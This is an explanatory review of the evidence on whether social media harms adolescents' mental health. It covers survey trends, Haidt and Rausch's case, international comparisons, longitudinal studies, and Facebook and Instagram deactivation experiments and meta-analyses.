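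In sextortion, a criminal typically poses as a girl, persuades a boy to send a naked picture, and then threatens to send it to everyone he knows unless the boy pays. Social media gives the criminal both a way to reach the boy and a list of people he knows. The evidence that sextortion causes harm is unusually direct, because investigators can read the messages and some boys have killed themselves within hours of the first threat. These cases don't show how many victims there are, since many boys never tell anyone.

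Feeds may also lead unhappy children to videos about self-harm and suicide. When a child watches one sad video, the software offers more, and the child may come to see despair as normal or self-harm as an answer. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two Amnesty International studies which found that TikTok's feed could draw children who engaged with mental health videos into streams of depressive and suicidal content. In November 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not done enough to assess and limit this risk. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

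Amnesty's work is fairly strong evidence that a feed can deliver such videos, but weaker evidence about how often they push a child towards self-harm. It would be unethical to show suicidal videos to randomly chosen children, and comparing children who watch them with those who don't is unreliable because those most at risk are also the most likely to watch. A fall in hospital visits for self-harm among a service's users after it suddenly removed such material could be better evidence. Suicides tend to rise after heavy newspaper coverage of a celebrity's suicide, which gives some reason for concern. Research on YouTube gives a reason for caution. Milli and colleagues recount that later studies found viewers often reached politically extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had thought YouTube's recommendations drew them into extremism.

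Finally, social media use may become compulsive, so that young people continue when they would rather stop, losing time for schoolwork, exercise or sleep. Michel and Gandon compare pulling down a feed to refresh it with playing a slot machine, because the user can't predict whether anything good will appear. Autoplay keeps content playing unless the user decides to stop. Michel and Gandon's paper reviews existing research and includes no new test. In February 2026, the European Commission named endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations as addictive features of TikTok (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). It warned that they could put users into an "autopilot mode" that weakens self-control, according to PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*.

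The share of teenagers who told Pew they use social media too much was 36% in 2022, 27% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, Nesi reports. Such large swings suggest that the answers depend on more than how much teenagers use it, perhaps including what they have been hearing about it. Regretting an evening online is also much milder than addiction. A better test would be to switch off autoplay and notifications for randomly chosen users and measure whether they use the app less and are glad of it. Companies are well placed to run such a test. Facebook has already removed advertisements for a small group of users and found that they stayed 7% longer, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

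### Routes to benefit

The same features can also help. Most teenagers in the Pew survey said social media made them feel more connected to their friends, let them show their creative side and gave them people who could support them in hard times. The share saying each of these things had fallen since 2022, and Nesi wonders whether short videos have replaced some of this contact. She also points out that teenagers have no memory of life before social media to compare it with, which makes their reports of benefit hard to interpret.

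Young people who can't find company nearby can probably gain the most from social media. A gay boy in a small town may know nobody else who is openly gay, and a girl with a rare illness may never have met another patient. Online they can find people like themselves, ask questions they wouldn't ask at home and feel less alone. The evidence comes mostly from what they say about their own experience, which is good evidence that they found support but weaker evidence that they would have been worse off without it. Researchers could test this better by following isolated teenagers as they gain or lose access, and Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media may make that possible.

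Social media can also help someone recognise an illness or find treatment. In the survey, 34% of teenagers got mental health information from it, rising to 40% of girls and 49% of Black teenagers. Most of those who did called it an important source. Again, the benefit depends on what they find, because bad advice is common and some posts make mental illness look glamorous. To show that the information did them good, a study would have to test whether those teenagers got help sooner and recovered better.

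### Why one feature affects people differently

The same features of social media can help or harm. A recommendation system may show a gay boy videos by happy gay adults and a depressed girl videos about wanting to die. It selects what each viewer is likely to watch and counts long viewing as success, whether the video consoles or hurts. A notification can bring a joke from a friend or a threat from a bully. A count of likes cheers up a boy who gets 80 and embarrasses one who gets three.

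The effect of social media also depends on what it replaces. Two hours of videos may be better than an evening alone with nothing to do, but not better than football practice. This may help explain why Kraut's team found that outgoing people benefited, while Ellison's survey pointed to benefits for students with low self-esteem, although the two studies also looked at different products and measured different things.

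Controls that let users adjust their feeds only partly solve the problem. Meta lets people press "Show less" on a post, which temporarily lowers its ranking score, and other platforms have similar controls. These work well for someone who is tired of football, but a depressed teenager who feels that only bleak videos match how she feels is unlikely to use them.

When some users gain and others lose, the effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose a new feed improves the mood of three lonely teenagers by 0.2 standard deviations each and worsens the mood of a fourth, already depressed teenager by 0.6. The average change is zero.

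## What population trends and surveys show

Every two years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, surveys a national sample of high-school students. It asks whether, in the past year, they felt so sad or hopeless for two weeks or more that they gave up some of their usual activities. In 2011, 28% said yes, about the same share as in 1999. In 2021, 42% did, including 57% of girls, as Education Week (2023) reported. CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026) shows that about two-thirds of this rise had reversed by 2025.

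| Felt persistently sad or hopeless | 2011 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 36% | 47% | 57% | 53% | 43% |
| Boys | 21% | 27% | 29% | 28% | 24% |
| All | 28% | 37% | 42% | 40% | 33% |

Suicidal thoughts have fallen further. The share of students who had seriously considered suicide dropped from 22% in 2021 to 14% in 2025, about the same as in 2009, and the share who had attempted it dropped from 10% to 6%. Sadness is the only one of these measures still worse than in 2015, according to CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026). Critics complained that the agency had left out important data (Wise, 2026, *CDC Teen Depression Report Shows Drops. Key Data Is Missing*), but a second government survey also shows a fall since 2021.

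That survey is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which covers people aged 12 and over. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs it and uses it to estimate how many teenagers have had a major depressive episode. SAMHSA's *Major Depressive Episode or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025) defines an episode as at least two weeks of feeling depressed or losing interest in things for most of the day, nearly every day, along with other problems such as poor sleep or thoughts of death. About 8% of 12- to 17-year-olds had an episode in 2010 and about 16% in 2019. Between 2011 and 2019, the share rose from 12% to 23% among girls and from under 5% to 9% among boys.

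The agency then changed how it ran the survey, so comparisons across 2020 are rough. Under the new method, the share fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, according to ADA News' *Teen depression, suicide rates decline*. In 2025 it was 15.1%, and 10.3% of teenagers had seriously thought about suicide, about the same as the year before (SAMHSA (2026)). By this measure, the improvement had stalled by 2025. The two surveys also produce different estimates. In 2025, 6% of students told the CDC that they had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 2.9% of teenagers in SAMHSA's survey. SAMHSA's survey includes 12- and 13-year-olds, and some teenagers may be less frank when they answer at home.

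The clearest long series on self-harm comes from emergency departments. Mercado and colleagues (2017) found that visits by girls aged 10 to 14 rose from 110 per 100,000 in 2009 to 318 in 2015, while boys' rates stayed about level. SAMHSA began asking teenagers about self-harm only in 2025, when 11.2% reported it and another 5.6% preferred not to say.

Suicide began rising earlier, in about 2007, before most teenagers had smartphones. Among 15- to 19-year-olds, the girls' rate rose from 2.4 per 100,000 in 2007 to 5.1 in 2015, and the boys' rate rose from 10.8 to 14.2. Yet the boys' rate had been 18.1 in 1990, so teenage suicide can rise substantially without social media. Among people aged 15 to 24, the rate fell from 15.2 in 2021 to 13.6 in 2022.

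Teenagers do not seem to have cut back on social media while their mental health improved. In 2023, the first year the CDC asked, 77% of high-school students used it several times a day (Langreo, 2024). In Minnesota, where students' mental health improved after the pandemic, about 80% of 11th-graders checked it at least several times a day in 2025 (Star Tribune's *Minnesota survey shows post-pandemic gains in student mental health*). Tenth-graders in King County, Washington, also reported better mental health in 2025 than in 2023. The share who spent at least three hours a day on screens outside schoolwork rose from 66% to 69% over the same period, though an official there did not consider the increase statistically significant (Auburn Reporter's *Less anxiety, more hope* (2026)).

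This is hard to reconcile with the view that hours on social media largely determine how many teenagers are ill. The hours could still be harmful, because the effects of the pandemic were fading at the same time and the recovery might have gone further without social media.

### Haidt and Rausch's case

In their chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, edited by Helliwell and colleagues, Haidt and Rausch make the fullest recent argument that social media caused a substantial part of the rise. They argue one side of the case, using seven lines of evidence.

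1. Surveys of young people. In their poll of Americans aged 18 to 27, 47% wished that TikTok had never been invented and 34% wished the same of Instagram, against 15% for YouTube.
2. Surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians. Meta itself questioned more than 1,000 clinicians, and 81% said social media made their patients' anxiety disorders worse.
3. Company documents. In 2022 a member of Snapchat's safety team wrote that users were sending in about 10,000 reports of sextortion a month, probably a small fraction of the cases.
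4. Cross-sectional studies, which compare different people at one time and mostly find more depression among heavy users.
5. Longitudinal studies, which follow people over time and in which heavy use often comes before depression.
6. Reduction experiments, in which people who cut down tend to feel somewhat better.
7. Natural experiments, in which mental health tended to worsen after fast internet or Facebook arrived.

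Haidt and Rausch accept that this evidence mainly concerns whether the products are safe today. To connect it to the historical trend, they estimate how many young people are harmed. They put the number of Americans aged 10 to 19 who use social media at about 39 million. If 45% of them lose sleep because of it, as in Pew's 2024 survey, that is 17.5 million people. If 13% receive unwanted sexual advances in a given week, as Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported in an internal survey, that is 5.7 million by their count, though 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million. They argue that harm on this scale should be visible in national figures, and that the timing fits because mental illness rose soon after teenagers got smartphones.

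The scale of a harm does not show how much of it is new. To explain a rise, Haidt and Rausch need to know how many more people are harmed now than would have suffered something similar in 2005, and surveys of current users cannot measure that difference.

They also estimate how cutting down on social media could affect a whole population. On a common well-being questionnaire, the average score is about 51, with a standard deviation (SD) of 7, and some researchers treat scores below 41 as a sign of probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 8% of people score below 41. In the experiments, cutting down raised well-being by 0.22 SD on average. If everyone's score rose by that much, about 5% would score below 41, roughly a third fewer people.

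The arithmetic is right, but Replication Index's *World Happiness, Anglo Youth Decline, & Social Media* objects that the calculation takes a result from experiments lasting a few weeks, often with college students, and assumes the effect would last and apply to adolescents. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, wrote most of this critique for the blog, but the objection is valid. The calculation also assumes that the people closest to depression gain as much as everyone else.

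### Other explanations for the rise

One rival explanation is that doctors began looking harder for depression and hospitals changed how they recorded it. Those changes could inflate medical records, but they would not directly affect students' answers to questionnaires. The explanation also fits poorly with Mercado's figures for self-harm, which come from a surveillance system that classifies injuries from case notes instead of billing codes. Teenagers may also have become more willing to admit to sadness, or to describe ordinary unhappiness that way. If that explained the whole trend, they would have to have become much less willing between 2021 and 2025, when reports of sadness fell.

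The pandemic explains even less of the original rise. Sadness rose by 14 percentage points between 2011 and 2021, and nine of those points came by 2019, before the pandemic. The pandemic better explains the 2021 peak and some of the improvement since.

Replication Index argues that Haidt and Rausch ignore housing costs, student debt and young people's economic prospects. These might matter, but American unemployment fell from nearly 10% in 2010 to under 4% in 2019, while teenagers' mental health worsened. An economic explanation would have to involve something that got worse in those years, such as housing costs, and explain why it affected 13-year-old girls so strongly.

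School is a better-supported explanation. *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide* (Hansen, Sabia and Schaller, 2022) found that teenage suicides in the United States fell sharply when schools closed in March 2020, and rose by 12% to 18% as students returned to classrooms. Teenagers were at home with their phones that spring, so this is hard to reconcile with the idea that time online is the main short-term cause of suicide. But American teenagers also went to school in 2005, before the rise, so school can explain the rise only if it became more stressful or lonelier, and social media might be one reason it did. Haidt and Rausch note that loneliness at school rose between 2012 and 2018 in 34 of the 35 countries with data.

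Family life is harder to test as a cause. In a union survey of 2,889 American educators, 92% said a lack of parental involvement contributed to students' mental health problems, while 84% said social media did. These are opinions about causes, and critics of social media can hardly count the 84% as evidence while ignoring the 92%.

### The rest of the world

*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) compared how people rated their lives in 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. Under-25s became happier in 85 of 136 countries. If social media alone made young people unhappy, they should have become unhappier almost everywhere. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, their ratings fell by an average of 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This group and Western Europe were the only two of ten world regions where young people's ratings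 fell both in absolute terms and relative to older adults'.

Helliwell and colleagues report that differences in use do not explain the pattern, because young people in the unhappier countries use social media about as much as those elsewhere. Latin America has heavy social media use and high youth well-being. Youth well-being has not fallen in the Middle East and North Africa, though heavy users there are more depressed and stressed than others.

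Haidt and Rausch cite other international evidence. Between 2015 and 2018, the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories in the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of school students that includes questions about their lives. This period is much shorter, and PISA covers one age group in school. Both sets of figures could be right if adolescents became less satisfied in those three years while young people's lives improved over the longer run. Life satisfaction can also rise with income in a country where depression is rising.

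Defenders of the social media explanation can argue that the same app does more damage in some societies than in others, and there is some support for this. Girls in Western Europe who use social media for more than seven hours a day rate their lives almost a full point lower than those who use it for less than an hour. The gap is little more than half as large for girls in the other 35 countries. For boys, it is almost half a point in Western Europe and practically zero elsewhere.

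Even the largest of these gaps would probably not explain the whole fall. If social media lowered life satisfaction by a full point for a quarter of young people and by a quarter of a point for everyone else, the average would fall by 0.44 points, about half the drop in the United States and the three countries grouped with it. The true figure might be higher, because PISA has no data on life satisfaction from those four countries and comparisons between users miss any harm that affects everyone.

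The report's chapter on 30 European countries gives a reason to take that last possibility seriously. It estimates that internet use is good for people when social media is uncommon among their peers and becomes harmful as social media spreads. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation for the decline in some countries, but not the full explanation. The international figures are compatible with that conclusion, and they count strongly against any account in which social media alone is enough to cause a decline.

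### How strong is the link between use and unhappiness?

The argument over the size of the link goes back to *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, a 2019 paper by the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. They used three large surveys of 355,358 adolescents and ran thousands of analyses, each combining the available questions in a different defensible way, to guard against researchers picking the one analysis that suits them. Adolescents who used more technology tended to have lower well-being, but technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation. The link with well-being was nearly as negative for eating potatoes and more negative for wearing glasses.

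Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, replied with Haidt and others that the paper had combined social media with television and other technology, and girls with boys. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) separated these and reran the analysis on the same surveys. Among girls, using social media one standard deviation (SD) more was associated with mental health 0.11 to 0.24 SD worse, depending on the survey and the analysis.

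Haidt and Rausch make the same criticism of a 2022 review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues. The correlation between social media use and overall well-being was close to zero (0.01), but overall well-being combined depression and anxiety with things like a sense of purpose and good relationships. When depression and anxiety were considered separately, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.18, so use accounted for about 2% of the variation in depression and about 3% in anxiety.

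Separating these groups and outcomes is reasonable, since Haidt's claim was about depression and anxiety in girls, not about everyone's sense of purpose. But Replication Index warns that anyone who keeps narrowing the question will find a larger effect somewhere. Researchers can avoid this by announcing in advance which group and outcome they will examine.

Part of the disagreement is over how to describe the same numbers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 100 use social media heavily. Twenty of these heavy users are depressed, as are 90 of the other 900 teenagers. Heavy users therefore have twice the risk of depression, 20% against 10%. Yet heavy use accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed teenagers are not heavy users. Orben and Przybylski would call this link tiny and Twenge would call it a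 doubling of risk, and both descriptions would be correct.

Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the study's criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. Haidt and Rausch report a ratio of 2.65 for girls, compared with 2.45 for sleeping less than seven hours a night and 1.22 for poverty. About a quarter of the girls were heavy users. These comparisons do not show whether the heavy use or the depression came first.

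The PISA survey of 2022 has the widest coverage, with over 270,000 students aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives on average, and satisfaction fell as hours rose. Boys showed this pattern only in Western Europe and the English-speaking countries. The heaviest users and students who never used social media were both more likely than light users to rate their lives a perfect 10, but also more likely to give a score of 4 or less. Presumably some non-users have a full life offline while others have nobody to message.

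Life satisfaction also varied with what students did online. Those who used the internet to communicate, learn, follow the news or make things tended to be more satisfied, at least at moderate levels of use. In separate data from Latin America, people who used services built for keeping in touch tended to be happier, while heavy users of services with algorithmic feeds tended to be less happy. This pattern would be expected if the benefits of the early products came from talking to friends, but it could also be that sociable teenagers choose WhatsApp and lonely ones choose TikTok.

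Helliwell and colleagues also compared social media use with students' sense of belonging at school. In the UK and Ireland, the difference in life satisfaction between girls at the 10th and 90th percentiles for belonging was four times as large as the difference between those at the same percentiles for social media use. Across all 47 countries, it was six times as large.

The comparison is a weaker reason than it seems for a school with a limited budget to work on belonging before Instagram use. Feeling that you belong is close to being happy with your life, so a student in a gloomy mood will give low answers to both questions, whereas hours on an app measure behavior rather than feeling. The two causes may also be connected, since a girl may feel left out at school because of what happened in a group chat.

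### Following the same teenagers over time

Odgers wrote in her 2024 review that where studies find a link over time, it suggests that young people who already have problems turn to social media, not that social media causes the problems. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't support this. They cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms, but they concede that some studies find effects in both directions.

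Within-person studies are more informative. They test whether a girl who uses social media more than is usual for her one year is more depressed than usual the next, and whether a girl who is unusually depressed uses it more a year later. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) tested both directions, using life satisfaction as its measure, in 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21. More use than usual predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls at 11 to 13, for boys at 14 and 15, and for both at 19. Lower satisfaction also predicted more use a year later, regardless of age or sex. The study therefore supports causation in both directions.

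The researchers suggested that the younger ages might reflect puberty, which girls reach earlier, and that 19 might reflect leaving home. When researchers look at many ages separately, some will stand out by chance, so the exact ages need confirmation. But the result is a reason to doubt that one average for ages 10 to 21 is very useful.

*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which has followed nearly 12,000 American children since they were 9 or 10. Over three years, the children's average social media use rose from about seven minutes a day to more than an hour. In the later years of the study, children who used social media more than was usual for them had slightly more depressive symptoms the following year, but having more symptoms than usual did not predict more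 use. This is some of the best evidence that use comes first, although the effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A child might also get a phone and become sadder for the same reason, such as changing schools or starting puberty early.

In 2026 Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester reported a different result after following about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years. Pupils who spent more time on social media than before did not go on to have more symptoms of anxiety or depression. The result may differ from Nagata's because many of the American children were going from almost no use to some, whereas most British pupils of that age already had accounts. Both studies relied on children's own reports of their use. They also tested for effects a year later, so they would miss any that passed within weeks.

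It may also be better to measure addictive use than hours. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths* (Xiao et al., 2025) followed 4,285 children from the ABCD study. Each year the children rated how much they agreed with statements such as that they felt a need to use social media more and more, had tried and failed to cut down, or used it to forget their problems. Nearly a third reported increasingly addictive use over time. By the end of the study, these children were about twice as likely to have shown suicidal behaviour as those whose scores stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour.

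The study did not compare screen time and addictive use on quite equal terms. The researchers measured screen time once, at about age 10, when few of the children used social media much, but tracked addictive use for several years afterwards. Journalists and researchers still often take the result to mean that compulsion matters and time does not. The study also leaves open whether addictive use causes distress or results from it. A child who uses Instagram to forget her problems may use it more as those problems grow. The link between compulsive use and distress also appears in the 43 countries surveyed for another chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, where adolescents with problematic use had more psychological complaints and lower life satisfaction. The link grew stronger between 2018 and 2022, and in most places it was stronger among teenagers from poorer families.

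### What teenagers report

Most teenagers do not say that the apps they use have hurt them. Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and, for the first time, asked in detail about three services separately. *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026) reports the share of each service's users who said it had hurt or helped them.

| | TikTok: hurt / helped | Snapchat: hurt / helped | Instagram: hurt / helped |
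|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 37% / 7% | 26% / 6% | 24% / 7% |
| Productivity | 29% / 16% | 22% / 13% | 21% / 14% |
| Mental health | 9% / 19% | 9% / 16% | 11% / 13% |
| Friendships | 4% / 24% | 7% / 44% | 6% / 36% |

About seven in ten users of each service said their experience was mostly positive, and only 3% called it mostly negative. Snapchat, which teenagers use the most for messaging, had the best results for friendships but the worst for bullying. Insults, rumours or physical threats had affected 27% of its users there, compared with about a fifth on the other two services. Among girls, 21% had had rumours spread about them on Snapchat, compared with 14% of boys.

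These answers are hard to reconcile with the regret Haidt and Rausch found among young adults. Some of the difference comes from what the surveys asked. In Pew's 2024 survey, 25% of girls said social media in general harmed their mental health, while only about one user in ten says so of any single app. A girl may think three apps together are bad for her without blaming any one of them. Young adults looking back may also see harms they missed at 15, or may be influenced by a decade of bad news about the companies.

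Teenagers' answers, whether positive or negative, don't settle whether social media caused the effects they describe. They can report its effect on their sleep more reliably, because they know what they were doing late at night. Even a small share can be many people. In a school where 1,000 students use Instagram, 110 would say it had hurt their mental health.

Parents are more pessimistic than teenagers. About a quarter told Pew that social media hurts their teenager's mental health, and 8% said it helps. Among teenagers on TikTok, 28% thought they spent too much time there, but 44% of parents thought so of their own child. Parents may notice tiredness and bad moods that their children deny, or news coverage may have influenced them.

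## What experiments show

Surveys can't easily separate the effects of social media from everything else about the people who use it heavily. Facebook's staged launch across American colleges, which began at Harvard in February 2004, offers a better test.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used Facebook's college-by-college launch to estimate its effect on students' mental health. They dated its arrival at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the colleges that had access. They combined these dates with a national student health survey that ran twice a year from 2000 to 2008. Their main analysis covers 359,827 responses. The survey asked about hopelessness, exhaustion, suicidal thoughts, anxiety, eating disorders and treatment for depression, and the researchers combined the answers into one index of poor mental health.

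In simplified form, their model is

poor mental health = college + survey date + β × Facebook + student's characteristics + chance

where "Facebook" is 1 if the site had reached the student's college and 0 if it had not. The college term removes lasting differences between colleges, and the date term removes changes that affected students everywhere, such as a weak job market. The number β is the extra change at colleges that had just gained Facebook. It came to 0.085 standard deviations (SD) in the direction of worse mental health, and values from about 0.02 to 0.15 are reasonably compatible with the data. By the researchers' conversion, that is like the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. It is also about a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

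Facebook went first to selective colleges, where students already had worse mental health. This would bias the estimate if their mental health was deteriorating faster, but it was not in the semesters before Facebook arrived. The researchers also compared students who took the same survey at the same college but had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time because they started college in different years. If anything, the harm was greater for students who had had access longer.

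The pattern fits the idea that Facebook made students compare themselves with others. The harm was greatest for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and so were more likely to see photos of parties they had missed. Facebook's arrival also changed what students believed about their classmates' drinking. The researchers found no significant evidence that the harm came from disruptive internet use, and almost no effect on anorexia or bulimia.

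The survey did not record which students used Facebook, so the estimate averages the roughly 85% who joined with those who did not. The students were in college, and Facebook had no News Feed for most of the period, so the study can't show how ranked videos affect 13-year-olds.

Other natural experiments use the spread of fast internet. In the volume edited by Helliwell and colleagues, Haidt and Rausch list studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, especially among young women and girls. The measures include questionnaires in Germany, hospital diagnoses in Italy and suicides in the United States. In England, the harm was greatest among heavy users and seemed to come from social networking sites in particular.

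Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result. Between 2000 and 2008, American areas that gained broadband had fewer suicides and better health, which the researchers attributed mainly to more jobs and less poverty. Few people used social media for most of that period, so the result does not contradict the later studies, but it shows that fast internet can change much besides social media use.

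### Paying people to log off

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 adult Facebook users before the American midterm elections of November 2018 and asked how much money each would want for deactivating their account for four weeks. Among the 61% who asked for less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate, and more than 90% of that group complied. Compared with the rest of the 61%, the paid group's well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety.

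Quitting Facebook freed an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone, but also more time with friends and family, which supports the theory that social media replaces time with other people. About 80% said the break had been good for them, and several weeks later those who had quit were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group. The researchers found little evidence that Facebook was better for people who commented and posted than for those who mostly scrolled. This fits poorly with the theory Zuckerberg cited in 2018 when he promised more "meaningful interactions".

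The largest trial took place before the 2020 US presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the app for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the trial measures the effect of five extra weeks off the app. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

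Deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. Changes of this size are comparable to four people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because it fell short of the researchers' threshold for statistical significance once they adjusted for having tested 61 outcomes, most of them political.

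Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. This comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating, but critics of Instagram would have predicted the result. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users.

Phone records show that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The trial therefore mostly compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and other apps people used instead. If those apps are as harmful as Instagram, quitting Instagram alone would do little good even if social media as a whole did a lot of harm.

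The researchers used the same data to check the methods of most earlier studies. They estimated the apps' effects by comparing heavy and light users, and again by following the same people over time, then compared both estimates with the experiment's results. Both methods were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes suggesting benefit where there was harm or the reverse. This is a reason to trust the surveys less, whichever side they seem to favour, although a check on adults over a few weeks may not apply to studies that follow children for years.

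*Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) describes a smaller trial of 220 emotionally distressed people aged 17 to 25, who might have more to gain from using social media less. Researchers randomly assigned some of them to use it for no more than an hour a day for three weeks. Haidt and Rausch report that this group became less depressed and anxious than the others and slept better. They also cite Meta's one-week Facebook experiment, which had results in the same direction.

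### The dispute over averages

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. In early 2024 Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, published a meta-analysis of 27 social media experiments. The average benefit was 0.088 standard deviations (SD), with a plausible range from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the range included zero, Ferguson concluded that the experiments undermined the claim that cutting down would improve teenagers' mental health. This conclusion was too strong, because the range also included a benefit of almost 0.2 SD.

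Haidt and Rausch replied on their blog, After Babel, in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*. One of their objections was that seven of the 27 studies did not test cutting down on social media. Most of these seven briefly exposed people to it in a laboratory. It is reasonable to study whether ten minutes of Instagram makes someone feel worse, but the result reveals little about the effects of giving it up for three weeks.

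They also objected that Ferguson had merged different outcomes into one score for each study, much as they had complained about Hancock's review. In Ferguson's own data, trials that measured symptoms of depression or anxiety showed an average benefit of 0.22 SD.

The sharpest dispute was over how long the trials lasted. Johannes Thrul and colleagues removed the seven studies and divided the remaining trials at one week. People who gave up social media felt worse on average in the shorter trials and better in the longer ones. Critics of Ferguson attribute this difference to withdrawal, as David Stein does in *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* on Shores of Academia. Someone who checks Instagram 50 times a day may be irritable for the first few days without it, so a one-day trial could record harm from a change that would help within a month.

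The statistician Matthew Jané criticised both sides' methods. In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response*, he denied that Haidt and Rausch's results "clearly indicate" a benefit from longer breaks. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, he also criticised Thrul's team for dividing the trials at one week. That cutoff groups a six-day trial with a one-day trial rather than with an eight-day one. An analyst who has seen the results can also choose the cutoff that produces the most striking contrast.

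Newer meta-analyses include more trials and report outcomes separately. Burnell, Meter and Andrade pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants in *The effects of social media restriction* (2025). These figures are the ones Haidt and Rausch quote, and they leave out some problematic results. May, Malouff and Meynadier looked only at depression in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025). The most recent, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (June 2026), covers 35 studies with 7,160 participants.

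| Analysis | Studies | Outcome | Average benefit of cutting down (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27, of any length | All outcomes merged | 0.09 |
| Thrul and colleagues | Ferguson's minus seven, under a week | All outcomes merged | −0.18 |
| Thrul and colleagues | Ferguson's minus seven, a week or more | All outcomes merged | 0.16 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | Depression | 0.19 |
| | | Anxiety | 0.28 |
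| | | Well-being | 0.22 |
| May and colleagues | 10 | Depression | 0.25 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | Depression | 0.22 |
| | | Anxiety | 0.19 |
| | | Well-being | 0.36 |

The results for depression now agree fairly well. The June 2026 analysis also found larger effects on depression in longer trials, using a test the researchers had specified in advance. This supports Haidt and Rausch's argument about duration, although longer trials may differ from short ones in other ways.

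The effect on well-being is less settled. Laura Lemahieu, a communication researcher at the University of Antwerp, led a meta-analysis of studies on complete breaks from social media, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025). It found no significant benefit, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. That headline is broader than the research, which measured mood and life satisfaction, not depression or anxiety.

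Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to describe the results. Burnell and her colleagues concluded that their results gave "only weak support" for restricting social media, while Haidt and Rausch cite the same results as evidence of consistent improvement. In *Researchers agree on a solid consensus*, Males lists estimates from both sides, none above 0.20 standard deviations, and dismisses them all as trivial or nothing.

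More seriously, the pooled estimates for depression leave out the largest trial. The June 2026 analysis has 7,160 participants, while 17,802 people completed the Facebook part of the 2020 election trial alone. The analysis required a comparison group with no restriction, which may be why it excluded a trial where everyone stayed off for at least a week. Small trials are often easier to publish when they find an effect, which can inflate the average. May and colleagues adjusted for this and still found 0.25 SD, but such adjustments are uncertain, and the largest trial found much less. For adults who cut down for a few weeks, a benefit between 0.05 and 0.25 SD seems most likely.

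### What a small average effect can mean

In the earlier example, a shift of 0.2 SD, which is close to the pooled estimates for depression, raised the share of teenagers above the cut-off from 10% to about 14%. A shift of 0.085 SD, the effect of Facebook's launch on college students, would raise it to about 11.6%. In a country with 25 million adolescents, the larger shift would put about one million more people above the cut-off, and the smaller one about 400,000.

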